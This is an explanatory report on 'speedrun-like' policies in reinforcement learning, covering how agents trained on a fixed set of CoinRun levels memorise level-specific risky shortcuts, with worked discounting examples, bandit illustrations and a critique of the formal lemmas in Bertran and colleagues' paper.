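# Speedrun-like policies in reinforcement learning: why training on a fixed set of levels rewards memorised shortcuts

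## What a speedrun-like policy is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in a game or simulated task, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers often train the agent repeatedly on a fixed set of game levels. It can then do well by learning those particular levels rather than the game in general. It may, for example, take a fast or risky route that works only because of what happens to lie ahead on a level it has played thousands of times. A speedrun-like policy is a way of playing that depends on such routes, and it tends to fail on levels the agent has not seen.

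The name comes from speedrunning, the hobby of finishing a video game as fast as possible. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) applied it to trained agents, using "speed-running policies" in the abstract and "speedrun-like policies" later with the same meaning. The paper explains the idea by comparing two human players. A speedrunner remembers the level perfectly, including how the game behaves, which hazards are coming and which sequence of inputs reaches the target fastest. A player new to the level knows only the general rules, such as how far a jump carries and which hazards are fatal. That player moves cautiously and can reach the goal without knowing what is coming.

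Both players are competent, but the speedrunner's inputs are of little use on a level where the hazards are in different places. A human speedrunner would notice this and slow down, but an agent whose training never rewarded slowing down may not have learned to play carefully.

Speedrunners of the building game *Minecraft* have separate rules for runs on a set seed and runs on a random seed. A seed is a short number or piece of text from which the game computes a world, and the same seed always gives the same world. Set-seed runners pick a world and can practise it without limit beforehand. PCGamesN's *A glimpse into the unpredictable world of Minecraft speedrunning* (2019) describes how random-seed runners land in an unfamiliar world and have to improvise. Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% Glitchless completion of Minecraft* lists a set-seed run of 1 minute 49 seconds from December 2022,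 while the random-seed record, from July 2026, is 6 minutes 39 seconds. ("Any%" means finishing the game by the quickest route, and "glitchless" means without using its bugs.) Knowing the layout explains only part of the difference, because set-seed runners also choose an unusually convenient world. Random-seed runners recover some of this advantage by restarting until they get a promising world.

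### CoinRun

Bertran and colleagues tested their ideas on CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of Sonic the Hedgehog. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never played.

The character starts at the far left of a level, with a single coin at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, worth 10 in the version that Bertran and colleagues used. A level ends when the character takes the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 time steps. The game gives no penalty for dying beyond the loss of the coin, and no bonus for speed. At each step the agent chooses among seven actions. It sees only a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, which stays centred on the character as it moves.

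A generator builds every level from a seed, as in Minecraft. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 at random. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, so an experimenter can restrict an agent to exactly 100 or 500 levels, or give it a new level every time.

Cobbe and colleagues deliberately made the game easy. With enough levels and training time, their agents learned to play all of them nearly optimally. The game's difficulty is therefore a poor explanation when an agent trained on a few hundred levels does badly on new ones, since the same kind of agent can handle such levels after more varied training.

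### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A crude policy for CoinRun would be "run right, and jump when an obstacle is close". In practice the policy is a neural network that takes in the image and outputs a probability for each of the seven actions. *Reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. In CoinRun it is 0 on every step except the one that reaches the coin.

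The *value* of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect, with later rewards discounted. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay. If r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second and so on, the value is the average, over everything that might happen, of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Bertran and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a coin worth 10 that arrives on the fiftieth step counts for 10 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 6.1. A policy that gets the coin on that step in eight attempts out of ten, and dies in the other two, has a value of about 4.9. Cobbe and colleagues used 0.999, which makes the same coin count for about 9.5. CoinRun gives no explicit reward for speed, but discounting makes an early coin worth more than a late one, and γ determines how much more.

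A *level* is one concrete layout of a game or task that a generator produces from a random seed. In their proofs, Bertran and colleagues treat a level as an *instance*, a fixed table in which the same sequence of actions always gives the same result. The *training set* is the levels on which the agent learns. The *test set* is other levels from the same generator, which the agent has never played. These have the same physics and the same kinds of obstacle in a different arrangement, so they require no new skill.

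An agent's return is the reward it collects in one attempt at a level. The *generalisation gap* is its average return on training levels minus its average return on new ones. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels scored about 99 out of 100 on those levels and about 80 on new ones, a gap of 19 points. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the gap vanished and agents scored about 98 on both.

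For years researchers commonly missed this gap because they tested agents on the same levels they had trained them on. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's short account of the CoinRun work, compares this to testing an ordinary machine-learning model on its training data. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports a more extreme case than CoinRun. Agents trained on a single level of the adventure game Zelda came close to the maximum score on that level, but on other levels they often did worse than a policy that picks actions at random.

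A gap of this kind is evidence of *overfitting*, meaning that the agent has fitted the details of its training levels instead of learning something that carries over to new ones. It does not establish that the agent is speedrunning, because an agent can also fail on a new level when an unfamiliar background disrupts its vision or when it explored too little during training. Bertran and colleagues are interested in a third cause, memorising a level's sequence of events, and they separate it from these two.

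*Partial observability* means that an agent's observations do not reveal everything that affects what happens next. In CoinRun, the agent cannot see beyond the edge of the window. A still image also does not show how fast the character is moving, and the right moment to jump depends on that speed. Cobbe and colleagues made velocity visible by painting two small squares in a corner of the image, which indicate the character's horizontal and vertical velocity.

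When the agent cannot see everything it needs, it has to estimate the rest from its history. Its *belief* is the summary of that history it uses to do so. For example, if a moving enemy has just left the picture, the agent can estimate the enemy's current position only if it remembers where the enemy was and which way it was heading. Bertran and colleagues therefore gave their agents an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. This memory is necessary for good play here, but it can also help the agent tell which training level it is on.

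### The running jump

Bertran and colleagues give one example of a speedrun-like move, in which the agent takes a running jump after it has already learned that no hazard will be where it lands.

Suppose the character is approaching a gap, and the spot where a full-speed jump would land is still outside the window. The generator sometimes puts an obstacle there. It makes sense for a player who knows only the rules of the game to go up to the edge, look, and then jump, which takes a few extra steps. On one particular training level, however, the landing spot is always clear. An agent that happens to take the gap at a run on that level reaches the coin sooner, the coin counts for slightly more, and training makes the running jump more likely next time. On a new level that looks the same up to this point, the agent jumps just as readily and may land on an obstacle.

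An agent trained on a fixed set of levels replays each one many times. Cobbe and colleagues trained each CoinRun agent for 256 million steps, and OpenAI reports that an average attempt takes about 100 steps. That makes some 2.5 million attempts, or about 5,000 for each level in a training set of 500. An agent that gets a new level every time meets each landing place only once, so it can't form a habit tied to one of them.

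The agent "knows" the landing place is clear only in the sense that its network has learned to produce a jump at that spot on that level, because jumping there has led to reward. The network need not contain a map of the level or anything resembling a plan.

Whether the jump is speedrun-like depends on how well it works across all the levels the generator could produce on which the agent would have seen exactly what it has seen so far. If a running jump is the best choice on average over those levels, it belongs to a *level-general policy*, one that uses only what holds across all levels the generator can produce. If it is best only on the level the agent has practised, it is a speedrun-like move. Bertran and colleagues likewise do not object to a running jump that also works well across other groups of training levels. An observer cannot tell which kind of jump it is from one success, and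 would need to see the agent on other levels or compare it with an agent that never played the same level twice.

### What the term excludes

In this report, a speedrun-like policy plays the game as its designers intended and relies on knowledge of the level's layout. It does not exploit bugs, as human speedrunners often do when, for instance, they slip through a wall that should be solid. If CoinRun had a bug that let the character pass through obstacles, an agent could use it on every level, including new ones, and would show no generalisation gap. The nearest human counterpart to a speedrun-like policy is the set-seed glitchless run in Minecraft, where the runner may memorise the world but may not use glitches. Bertran and colleagues use the phrase "instance-specific exploits", but by "exploit" they mean using knowledge about one level.

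The term also excludes policies that exploit a badly written reward. If CoinRun gave a small reward for every step to the right, an agent might shuffle back and forth near the start forever and ignore the coin. The fault would be in the reward, and training on more levels would not fix it, because shuffling would be rewarded on all of them. CoinRun's actual reward is sound. A speedrun-like agent collects the coin, as the designers intended, and does so very well on the training levels.

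An agent that runs at full speed across open ground, with no danger in view and none that could reach it in time, is playing well rather than speedrunning, because speed there is safe on any level. Careful play in CoinRun can be fast, and an agent that slowed down on open ground would lose value on every level.

These cases can overlap. If a bug works only at one spot on one level, an agent that relies on it has also memorised part of the layout, and it would fail elsewhere for the same reason as the agent with the running jump. Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. The agent that lands on an obstacle was still pursuing the intended goal of reaching the coin.

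## Why knowing the layout makes fast, risky routes pay

A running jump onto ground the agent cannot see saves time but risks losing the coin. Whether the jump is worthwhile depends on how often the landing spot is deadly and whether the agent can tell in advance which levels those are. A small worked example shows how much that knowledge is worth. Its routes and hazards are invented for this report, but the coin's value of 10 and the discount factor of 0.99 come from Bertran and colleagues.

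### Two routes to one coin

Every level in the example has a gap that the agent can cross in two ways. The safe route avoids the landing spot, takes 60 steps and never fails. The blind jump takes 40 steps, but on 20% of levels a hidden hazard kills the agent when it lands. The agent takes the coin on the step after the route ends, so the coin's value is multiplied by γ^60 on the safe route and by γ^40 after a jump.

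- Always taking the safe route is worth 10 × 0.99⁶⁰, or 5.47.
- A jump on a clear level is worth 10 × 0.99⁴⁰, or 6.69, and a jump on a hazardous level is worth nothing. Always jumping is therefore worth 0.8 × 6.69, or 5.35.

For a player who knows the game but not the level, caution is slightly better.

Suppose the agent has trained on a large fixed set of these levels, a fifth of them hazardous, and has learned which are which. It jumps on the clear levels and takes the safe route on the others, for an average value of 0.8 × 6.69 + 0.2 × 5.47 = 6.45. Training that maximises value will favour this agent over the cautious one, because its value is about 18% higher and it never dies either.

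The memorising agent's behaviour on a new level depends on how its network responds to an unfamiliar layout. One simple possibility is that it treats each new level like a randomly chosen training level. It then jumps on 80% of new levels, whether or not they are clear, and a fifth of those jumps are fatal. Its value on new levels is 0.8 × 5.35 + 0.2 × 5.47, or 5.38. It survives 84% of the time, compared with 100% for the cautious agent.

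The two values on new levels, 5.38 and 5.47, are close even though the agents' death rates are very different. Discounting rewards reaching the coin early, so the jumps that succeed nearly make up for the ones that fail. The difference is much clearer in undiscounted return, where the jumping agent averages 8.4 on new levels and the cautious one averages 10. On the training levels, both average exactly 10 and differ only in speed.

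### The break-even hazard rate

Let h be the share of levels with a hidden hazard. For an agent that cannot tell which levels those are, the blind jump is the better choice when

(1 − h) × 10 × γ⁴⁰ > 10 × γ⁶⁰

Dividing both sides by 10 × γ⁴⁰ leaves 1 − h > γ²⁰, so jumping pays when

h < 1 − γ²⁰

The break-even hazard rate depends only on γ and the 20 steps saved, because the coin's value and the 40 steps common to both routes cancel out. With γ at 0.99, the rate is about 18.2%, so a hazard on 20% of levels is just enough to make caution the better general policy.

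*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) interprets the γ in this formula as a chance of survival. Discounting by γ at every step gives the same values as not discounting in a game that has probability γ of continuing after each step. An agent with γ at 0.99 therefore behaves as if each step carried a 1% chance of losing all future reward. A 20-step detour reduces the value of the rewards after it as much as an 18.2% chance of death would, even if nothing along the detour can hurt the agent. The paper presents discounting partly as a way to make policies robust to risks that were absent in training. In the two-route example it can have the opposite effect, because the agent accepts a real danger on the short route to avoid the imaginary risk that discounting adds to each step of the detour.

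The twenty-step saving is a generous assumption. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, CoinRun attempts lasted 45 to 50 steps on average, and the speed differences on training levels were only a few steps. If a jump saves 5 steps, the break-even rate falls to 4.9%.

The strength of the incentive also depends heavily on time pressure. The following table varies only the penalty per step, with the same two routes and 20% hazard rate.

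| Cost of time | Break-even hazard rate | Always safe | Always jump | Jump only on levels known to be clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.98 | 33.2% | 2.98 | 3.57 | 4.16 |
| γ = 0.99 | 18.2% | 5.47 | 5.35 | 6.45 |
| γ = 0.999 | 2.0% | 9.42 | 7.69 | 9.57 |
| No discounting, penalty of 0.05 per step | 10% | 7.00 | 6.00 | 7.80 |
| No discounting, no penalty | 0% | 10 | 8 | 10 |

With a discount factor of 0.98, jumping blind becomes the best policy for an agent that doesn't know the level, so an agent that always jumped would not be speedrunning in the sense used here, even though it would die on a fifth of levels. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that doesn't know the level should almost never jump, and one that does can expect a return less than 2% higher than the safe route gives. Cobbe and colleagues chose 0.999 because a good CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish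 a level. A strong preference for speed therefore probably doesn't fully explain the 19-point gap they found with 500 training levels.

A penalty per step works much like discounting. If the penalty is c per step and a fatal attempt also lasts 40 steps, the jump saves 20c and risks a coin worth 10, so the break-even rate is 2c. A penalty of about 0.09 per step gives roughly the same rate as a γ of 0.99. In practice a fatal jump ends the attempt sooner, so the agent receives less of the penalty and the jump is a little more attractive.

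With neither discounting nor a penalty, the agent that knows the layout and the cautious agent both earn 10. Training then neither favours nor discourages the jump on clear levels, and which habit the agent learns may depend on which it finds first. The tie also assumes that the safe route carries no risk. If the agent sometimes slips, and each extra step carries a 1% chance of death, the arithmetic is the same as with γ at 0.99, and knowing where to jump again raises the expected reward.

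*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) gives some evidence that agents can fail on new levels even when future rewards are not discounted. Its task was a five-by-five grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point for stepping into the lava, and got nothing if they ran out of time. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard agent still walked into lava on new ones. However, the agents died about as often when they could see the whole grid as when they could see only the cells around them. Hidden hazards therefore explain little of this failure, which may come more from poor recognition of lava than from memorised routes.

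### Lucky samples and level identification

A fixed training set can teach the blind jump in two different ways, and adding levels reliably cures only one of them.

The first is a lucky sample. Suppose an experimenter draws 10 levels, and the agent cannot tell them apart, so it has to follow the same route on all of them. On average 2 of the 10 have a hazard. The chance that at most 1 does is

0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.38

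In those cases the hazard rate in the training set is 10% or less, well below break-even, so always jumping is the best policy on the training levels. It is worth 6.02 there with one hazard and 6.69 with none. The agent concludes from too few levels that jumping is generally safe enough, without memorising anything about any particular level.

Bertran and colleagues prove that this kind of luck averages out for any policy chosen before the levels are drawn. Some training sets make the policy look better than it is and others make it look worse, but its average score over all possible training sets is its true value. Training, however, selects a policy after the levels are drawn, so it tends to select one that scores above its true value on those levels.

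More levels make a misleading sample less likely, but the improvement is slow in this example. The chance that always jumping looks better than caution is still about 36% with 100 levels, and falls to 17% with 500 and 2% with 2,000. The true hazard rate of 20% is so close to the break-even rate of 18.2% that many levels are needed to tell which policy is better. For the same reason, choosing the wrong one reduces the expected return only slightly. If 40% of levels had a hazard, always jumping would look better about 5% of the time with 10 levels and almost never with 100.

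The second way is level identification, in which the agent works out which training level it is on from how the level looks or what happens in it. This can help even when the training sample is perfectly representative. If exactly 2,000 of 10,000 training levels are hazardous, an agent that can tell all the levels apart still earns 6.45 by jumping only where it is safe. The advantage does not shrink as the set grows, provided the agent can still distinguish the levels before it has to decide whether to jump.

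That condition matters because levels that look the same up to the jump must share one decision. If the levels come in random pairs that the agent cannot tell apart, it should jump only when both levels in a pair are clear, since one hazard in two is far above break-even. The most it can earn is then 6.25. With groups of five, the figure is 5.87, and it approaches the cautious agent's 5.47 as the groups grow larger. The lucky sample is the extreme case in which the whole training set forms a single group.

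In practice, a larger training set probably weakens both causes. More levels will tend to look alike, and the agent gets less practice on each one. A CoinRun agent trained on 16,000 levels plays each about 160 times, compared with 5,000 times for a set of 500. Cobbe and colleagues still saw some overfitting at 16,000 levels. A lucky draw is a poor explanation for it, because a sample that large would rarely misrepresent a common hazard. Level identification could explain it, and so could overfitting to the look of the training levels.

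With only one training level the two causes merge, because the agent has nothing to identify and a sample of one can hardly be representative. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports an experiment of this kind. Two kinds of agent, both with a discount factor of 0.99, trained for a million steps on a single map where a bridge crosses a lake of lava, so they had no reason to check where the bridge was. When the bridge was then moved by one cell, their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

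### Information that is missing on new levels

The advantage of identifying the level is an example of what decision theorists call the value of information. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If information is free, a decision made after receiving it is worth at least as much, on average, as one made without it, and worth more if there is any chance that the information will change the decision.

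The proof depends on the order of averaging and choosing. An uninformed agent averages each option's value over all possible situations, then picks the option with the highest average. In the two-route example, the averages are 5.47 and 5.35, so it gets 5.47. An informed agent picks the best option in each situation, and the averaging comes afterwards. It gets 6.69 on the clear levels and 5.47 on the others, for an average of 6.45. Picking the best option in each situation can never give a lower average than picking one option for all of them.

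The theorem depends on conditions that Skyrms spells out. One is that the decision-maker is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly when the information arrives. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people often cannot be certain of this, and that turning down free information can then be rational. Neth's example is a stranger at a racetrack who offers a tip on the horses. Someone who knows how much weight to give the tip loses nothing by listening, but someone who might be taken in could do better to bet before hearing it.

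On the training levels, an agent that recognises levels has accurate cues about which level it is on, and thousands of attempts have taught it how to use them. The same cues are worthless on a new level, because that level is not in the training set. If the network responds to a familiar-looking background or opening as it did in training, it acts on wrong information about the layout. A designer who cares about new levels might therefore prefer an agent that never had the cues, even though they are readily available and useful throughout training.

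Recognising levels does no harm if the agent uses what it knows on familiar levels and takes the safe route on the rest. Such an agent would earn 6.45 on the training levels and 5.47 on new ones, at least as much as the cautious agent earns on each. But once an agent knows every training level, it meets no unfamiliar ones in training, so it earns the same training reward whether or not it has learned to take the safe route when it doesn't recognise a level.

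A penalty for dying has the same problem. Suppose dying subtracts 10 points, discounted in the same way as a coin collected after a jump. The break-even rate halves to 9.1%, and the value of always jumping falls from 5.35 to 4.01, so an agent that cannot tell levels apart has a much stronger reason to be careful. The agent that knows its levels still earns 6.45 in training, because it never dies there. On new levels, if it matches each one to a random training level as before, the penalty lowers its value from 5.38 to 4.31.

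Kenton and colleagues used such a penalty in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only danger. The agent gained 5 points for reaching the coin and lost 5 for falling into the lava. As in the two-route example, it could not save itself once it was in the air. They trained agents on 10 to 200 levels and found that agents that played perfectly on a small training set could still fall into the lava on new levels.

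## Levels as fixed tables of outcomes: the formal argument

The two-route example involves one gap and one hidden hazard, but Bertran and colleagues argue that any game changes when an agent repeatedly plays the same limited set of levels. The generator defines a game in which what happens next is random, but on a level the agent has played before, those outcomes are already fixed and the agent can learn them.

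### A level as a tree of outcomes

At every step the game is in some *state* s, which the agent may not see in full. When the agent takes an action a, the game produces a reward r and a new state s′ with probability T(r, s′ | s, a), where the bar means "given". The agent then receives a new observation. The probabilities depend on the current state and not on how the game reached it, which is the *Markov property*. Such a game is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

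An instance is a function that takes a sequence of actions and returns everything that follows from it:

τ(a₁, a₂, …, aₜ) = the states, observations and rewards up to step t

We can construct a level on paper by randomly drawing a starting state and a visual style, such as a background, that lasts for the whole level. We then draw one outcome from T for each action available at the start, one for each action available after each of those outcomes, and so on. Once we have written down all the outcomes, nothing about the level is random.

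The outcomes form a tree, with one branch for each action at every point. Bertran and colleagues illustrate this with a *bandit*, a simple game named after the slot machine. The player pulls one of several arms, and each pull pays 1 or nothing. Suppose arm A pays with probability 0.6, arm B pays with probability 0.3, and an attempt consists of two pulls. One possible instance looks like this:

```
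start
├── pull A: pays 0
│   ├── pull A: pays 1
│   └── pull B: pays 0
└── pull B: pays 1
    ├── pull A: pays 0
    └── pull B: pays 1
```

On this instance, pulling B twice earns 2 and pulling A twice earns 1. But averaged over all possible instances, pulling A twice earns 1.2 and pulling B twice earns 0.6.

Trees for real games are too large to write down. CoinRun has seven actions, so 50 steps allow 7⁵⁰ sequences, or about 2 × 10⁴². An agent visits only a tiny part of such a tree, but the whole tree is still useful in proofs because it does not depend on how the agent explores. Any weakness that follows from the tree alone will therefore remain however thoroughly the agent searches its training levels.

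### Why the current state is no longer enough

The bandit has only one state, so in the true game arm A gives a reward 60% of the time, whatever happened before. But in the tree above, a second pull of A gives a reward of 1 if the first pull was also A, and nothing if the first pull was B. On a single instance, the next reward depends on the whole sequence of actions.

When there are several instances, past rewards and observations matter too, because they help identify which instance the agent is on. Suppose the training set contains a second tree, in which the first pull of A gives a reward of 1 and a second pull of A gives nothing. If the agent starts with A and gets nothing, it must be on the original tree, so pulling A again is certain to give a reward. If the first pull gives a reward, the agent is on the second tree, and pulling A again is certain to give nothing. The state is the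 same in both cases, and in the true game the second pull would still have a 60% chance of giving a reward.

For a training set I and a history h, the probabilities the agent faces are

T_I(r, s′ | h, a) = the share of compatible instances on which action a leads to r and s′

An instance is compatible if its tree contains a branch that matches the history h. This formula depends on the history, which in general cannot be replaced by the current state, so the Markov property fails on the training set even though it holds in the underlying game.

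Bertran and colleagues' Lemma 1 connects the two sets of probabilities:

E_I[T_I(r, s′ | h, a)] = T(r, s′ | s, a)

Here E_I is the average over all the training sets that could have produced h, weighted by how likely each one is, and s is the last state in h. The equation holds because picking a random training set and then a random compatible instance from it is the same as picking a random compatible instance directly. The outcome of action a at that point in that instance's tree came from T, which depended only on s. In the bandit, the next pull of A pays on 60% of all possible instances, although its outcome on any particular instance is fixed.

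Bertran and colleagues conclude that with enough instances the training set becomes indistinguishable from the true game. This is right for histories of a given length, but the number of instances required can grow very quickly with length. Two random instances of the bandit give the same outcome on a given pull of A with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If an agent trained on 500 instances pulls A repeatedly, an average of only 0.2 other instances still match its history after 12 pulls. From then on it can usually play from memory. After 50 pulls, it would take about 160 trillion instances for an average of one other to match. Most steps in a platform game are more predictable than a slot machine's payouts, so it takes a longer history to identify a level in CoinRun.

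CoinRun also differs from the bandit because its layout is fixed before play begins. The layout can therefore count as part of the hidden state, which is then enough to predict what comes next, even on the training set. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS made a similar point about Bertran and colleagues' paper, that the actual state is the instance together with s. The problem is then that the start of a level may be compatible with only one continuation in a set of 500 levels, although it is compatible with a huge number in the full game. The agent can therefore make a confident prediction that would be unjustified outside that set.

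### An unbiased score, until training uses it

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, averaged over every level the generator can produce, and V_I(π) its average value on the training set. Lemma 2 states formally that lucky and unlucky training sets average out:

E_I[V_I(π)] = V(π)

The paper proves the result for a policy's value from any point in a game onwards, but the version for a whole attempt contains the main idea.

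The proof has three steps. First, a value is a sum of discounted rewards, so its average is the sum of the averages of those discounted rewards. Second, the policy's action probabilities don't depend on the training set, so they can be moved outside the average over training sets. Third, this leaves an average of the probability of each sequence of outcomes given the actions, and applying Lemma 1 repeatedly shows that this average equals the sequence's probability in the true game.

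Another NeurIPS reviewer of Bertran and colleagues' paper questioned the second step. If the policy depends on the training set, its action probabilities change with the set and cannot be moved outside the average. The objection is correct, so the lemma covers only policies chosen before the levels are drawn.

For trained policies, the upward error follows from an inequality that holds for any collection of policies:

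E_I[max V_I(π)] ≥ max E_I[V_I(π)] = max V(π)

As in the value-of-information argument, the choice of policy can vary with the training levels on the left side of the inequality but is fixed on the right. The highest training score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best true value of any policy in the collection. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) uses the same inequality for ordinary machine learning, with losses in place of values.

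In the two-pull bandit, the best sequence for each instance earns an average of 1.53 on that instance, but no policy can earn more than 1.2 in expectation on a new one. Lemma 2 is still useful for testing, because a score on new levels is a fair estimate of performance for an agent that was not trained on them.

### What the best policy needs to know

A policy has to base its actions on some summary of its history, and Lemma 3 compares two such summaries. The *state belief* gives the probability of each hidden state the game might currently be in. The *instance belief* gives the probability of each training level the agent might be on, together with the agent's position in that level's tree.

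In the true game, the state belief contains everything useful in the history. This is an older result about POMDPs, which follows from the Markov property. On the training set, the instance belief contains everything useful, because the instance and the position in its tree determine every later outcome. Let π_I be the best policy for the training set that uses the instance belief. Lemma 3 then has two parts:

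- V_I(π_I) ≥ the highest V_I of any policy that uses only the state belief
- the highest V of any policy that uses only the state belief ≥ V(π_I)

Both inequalities hold because a policy that uses only a summary of the history can't beat the best policy that uses the whole history. On the training set, π_I does as well as that best policy, so a policy using only the state belief can at most equal π_I. In the true game, the best policy using only the state belief does as well as any policy using the whole history, so π_I can at most equal it.

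The inequalities in Lemma 3 are "at least", so the lemma allows a tie. In the two-route example without discounting, the cautious agent and the one that knew the layout both earned 10 on the training levels. The reviewer who raised the point about the hidden state also noted that Lemma 3 need not imply a worse policy, only that the agent is prone to learn one. The published paper uses this weaker wording next to the lemma, but its closing discussion makes the stronger claim that the best policy for a finite set of levels identifies the level and replays a memorised sequence. That is true in some games, but Lemma 3 does not prove it for all of them.

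The lemma also compares the best possible policies, which a training run may never find. An agent might stop improving well before it can tell its levels apart. As the same reviewer pointed out, experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real agents overspecialise.

The word "belief" can also mislead here. Training shapes the numbers in an agent's LSTM only through their effect on reward. The reviewer warned that calling them a belief may credit them with properties nobody has demonstrated, and suggested speaking of processed histories instead. The proof works with either term, because it requires only that some summary helps on the training levels and a different one helps in the game as a whole. In the reviewer's reading, an agent can then specialise both in what its memory keeps and in how its policy uses it.

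### A bandit with seven arms

In the appendix to their paper, Bertran and colleagues use a larger bandit to show that the inequalities in Lemma 3 can hold by a wide margin. One arm gives a reward with probability p, and each of the others gives a reward with a lower probability q. The numbers below are for seven arms, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.3.

There is only one state, so the state belief never changes. A policy that depends only on this belief must use the same probabilities for the seven arms on every pull. The best such policy always pulls the best arm and earns an average of 0.6 per pull on any instance chosen independently of the policy.

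An agent that has memorised one instance can do better on that instance. At each point in the tree, it needs only one of the seven arms to give a reward. All seven fail with probability 0.4 × 0.7⁶, or about 0.047, so the agent's average reward is about 0.95 per pull.

On a new instance, the memorised sequence of arms is unrelated to where the payoffs are. If the agent chose at random among the paying arms, and among all seven when none paid, the best arm makes up about 27% of its sequence. The agent therefore earns an average of 0.27 × 0.6 + 0.73 × 0.3, or about 0.38, per pull.

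The difference grows with the number of arms:

| Arms | Memorised sequence on its own instance | Memorised sequence on a new instance | Always the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

With many arms, at least one arm gives a reward at nearly every point in the tree, but it is rarely the arm that is best on average. A policy that memorises these rewarding arms therefore scores close to the maximum on the training instance and close to the minimum on a new one.

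0.95 is a lower bound, because an agent that knows the whole tree can also plan ahead. When several arms give a reward, it can choose one that leads to more arms that do. With seven arms, about 94% of instances contain a sequence of arms that gives a reward on every pull, however long the game lasts.

The result on new instances also depends on choices that don't affect training reward. An agent that pulls the best arm whenever it pays, or whenever no arm does, earns the same on the training instance as one that avoids the best arm whenever another pays. On a new instance, the first agent earns 0.49 per pull and the second earns 0.32, both less than the simple policy.

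The bandit is an extreme case, since its rewards are pure noise and an agent can learn nothing from one instance about another except which arm is best. A CoinRun agent that memorises a route also practises jumping and recognising obstacles, and those skills carry over to other levels. The bandit also has no danger and no reward for speed. It shows that memorising can earn high reward in training and low reward elsewhere, but a memorised policy becomes fast and risky only in a game where taking longer lowers the reward and the agent can skip precautions.

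### How much a policy reveals about its training levels

Lemma 4 limits how far a training score can be from the true value, in terms of *mutual information*. Here, this measures how much someone could learn about the training levels by inspecting the trained policy. It is zero when the policy doesn't depend on the levels, and it grows as that dependence gets stronger. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

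If every value lies between −C/2 and C/2, the training set contains n levels, and MI is the mutual information between those levels and the policy, the lemma is

E_I |V_I(π) − V(π)| ≤ √(2C² × MI / n)

Bertran and colleagues take the result from Xu and Raginsky. The proof starts with the trained policy's scores on n fresh levels not used in its training. By Lemma 2, its average score on these levels is its true value, and the random variation around that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The real training levels differ from the fresh ones only in that the policy depends on them. Mutual information measures the strength of that dependence, and Xu and Raginsky prove that it limits how far the dependence can shift the average score.

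The seven-arm bandit lets us check the bound. With one instance and one pull, the agent's choice of arm carries about 1.03 nats of information about the instance. Xu and Raginsky's version of the bound then limits the average gap to 0.72. The actual gap is 0.95 − 0.38 = 0.57, so the bound holds and is reasonably tight.

The bound is much less informative for CoinRun. Values there run from 0 to 10, which makes C equal to 20. With 500 levels, the bound is √(1.6 × MI), which reaches 10 when the policy contains 62.5 nats of information about its training set. That is less than a fifth of a bit per level. No gap can be larger than 10, so beyond that point the bound adds no constraint.

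The bound in Lemma 4 is weak partly because its constant, 20, is loose. Xu and Raginsky's theorem instead uses half the width of the range, which is 5 for CoinRun. With this constant the bound is √(0.1 × MI), which reaches 10 only at 1,000 nats, or 2 nats per level. In the two-route example, knowing which of 500 landing spots are clear takes about 250 nats, so the sharper bound is 5.0, compared with an actual gap of about 1.1.

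Bertran and colleagues did not estimate how much information a CoinRun agent carries, so the amount is unknown. A list of 500 seeds out of four billion contains about 11,000 nats, so the theoretical maximum is far above either threshold. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) describes the large number of parameters in modern networks as a general difficulty for bounds of this type.

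The formula also helps to explain when adding levels works. If the policy's total information about the levels stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. But if the agent memorises a fixed amount about every level, MI grows in proportion to n and the bound doesn't change. The bound shrinks only if the information per level falls, which happens only when the agent can no longer memorise each level or no longer benefits from doing so.

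Lemma 4 as printed contains a small error. A policy that always pulls the best arm, whatever the training set, has zero mutual information with that set, so the lemma implies that its training score always equals its true value. Yet on one pull the score is either 0 or 1, while the true value is 0.6, so the average absolute difference is 0.48. The theorem that Bertran and colleagues cite limits the size of the average gap, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Xu and Raginsky limit the average size of the gap in a separate theorem, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the mutual information. *A unified framework for information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2023) describes an extra term of this kind as unavoidable. With 500 CoinRun levels, the log 2 term adds at most about 0.26 points to the bound, so the correction makes little practical difference.

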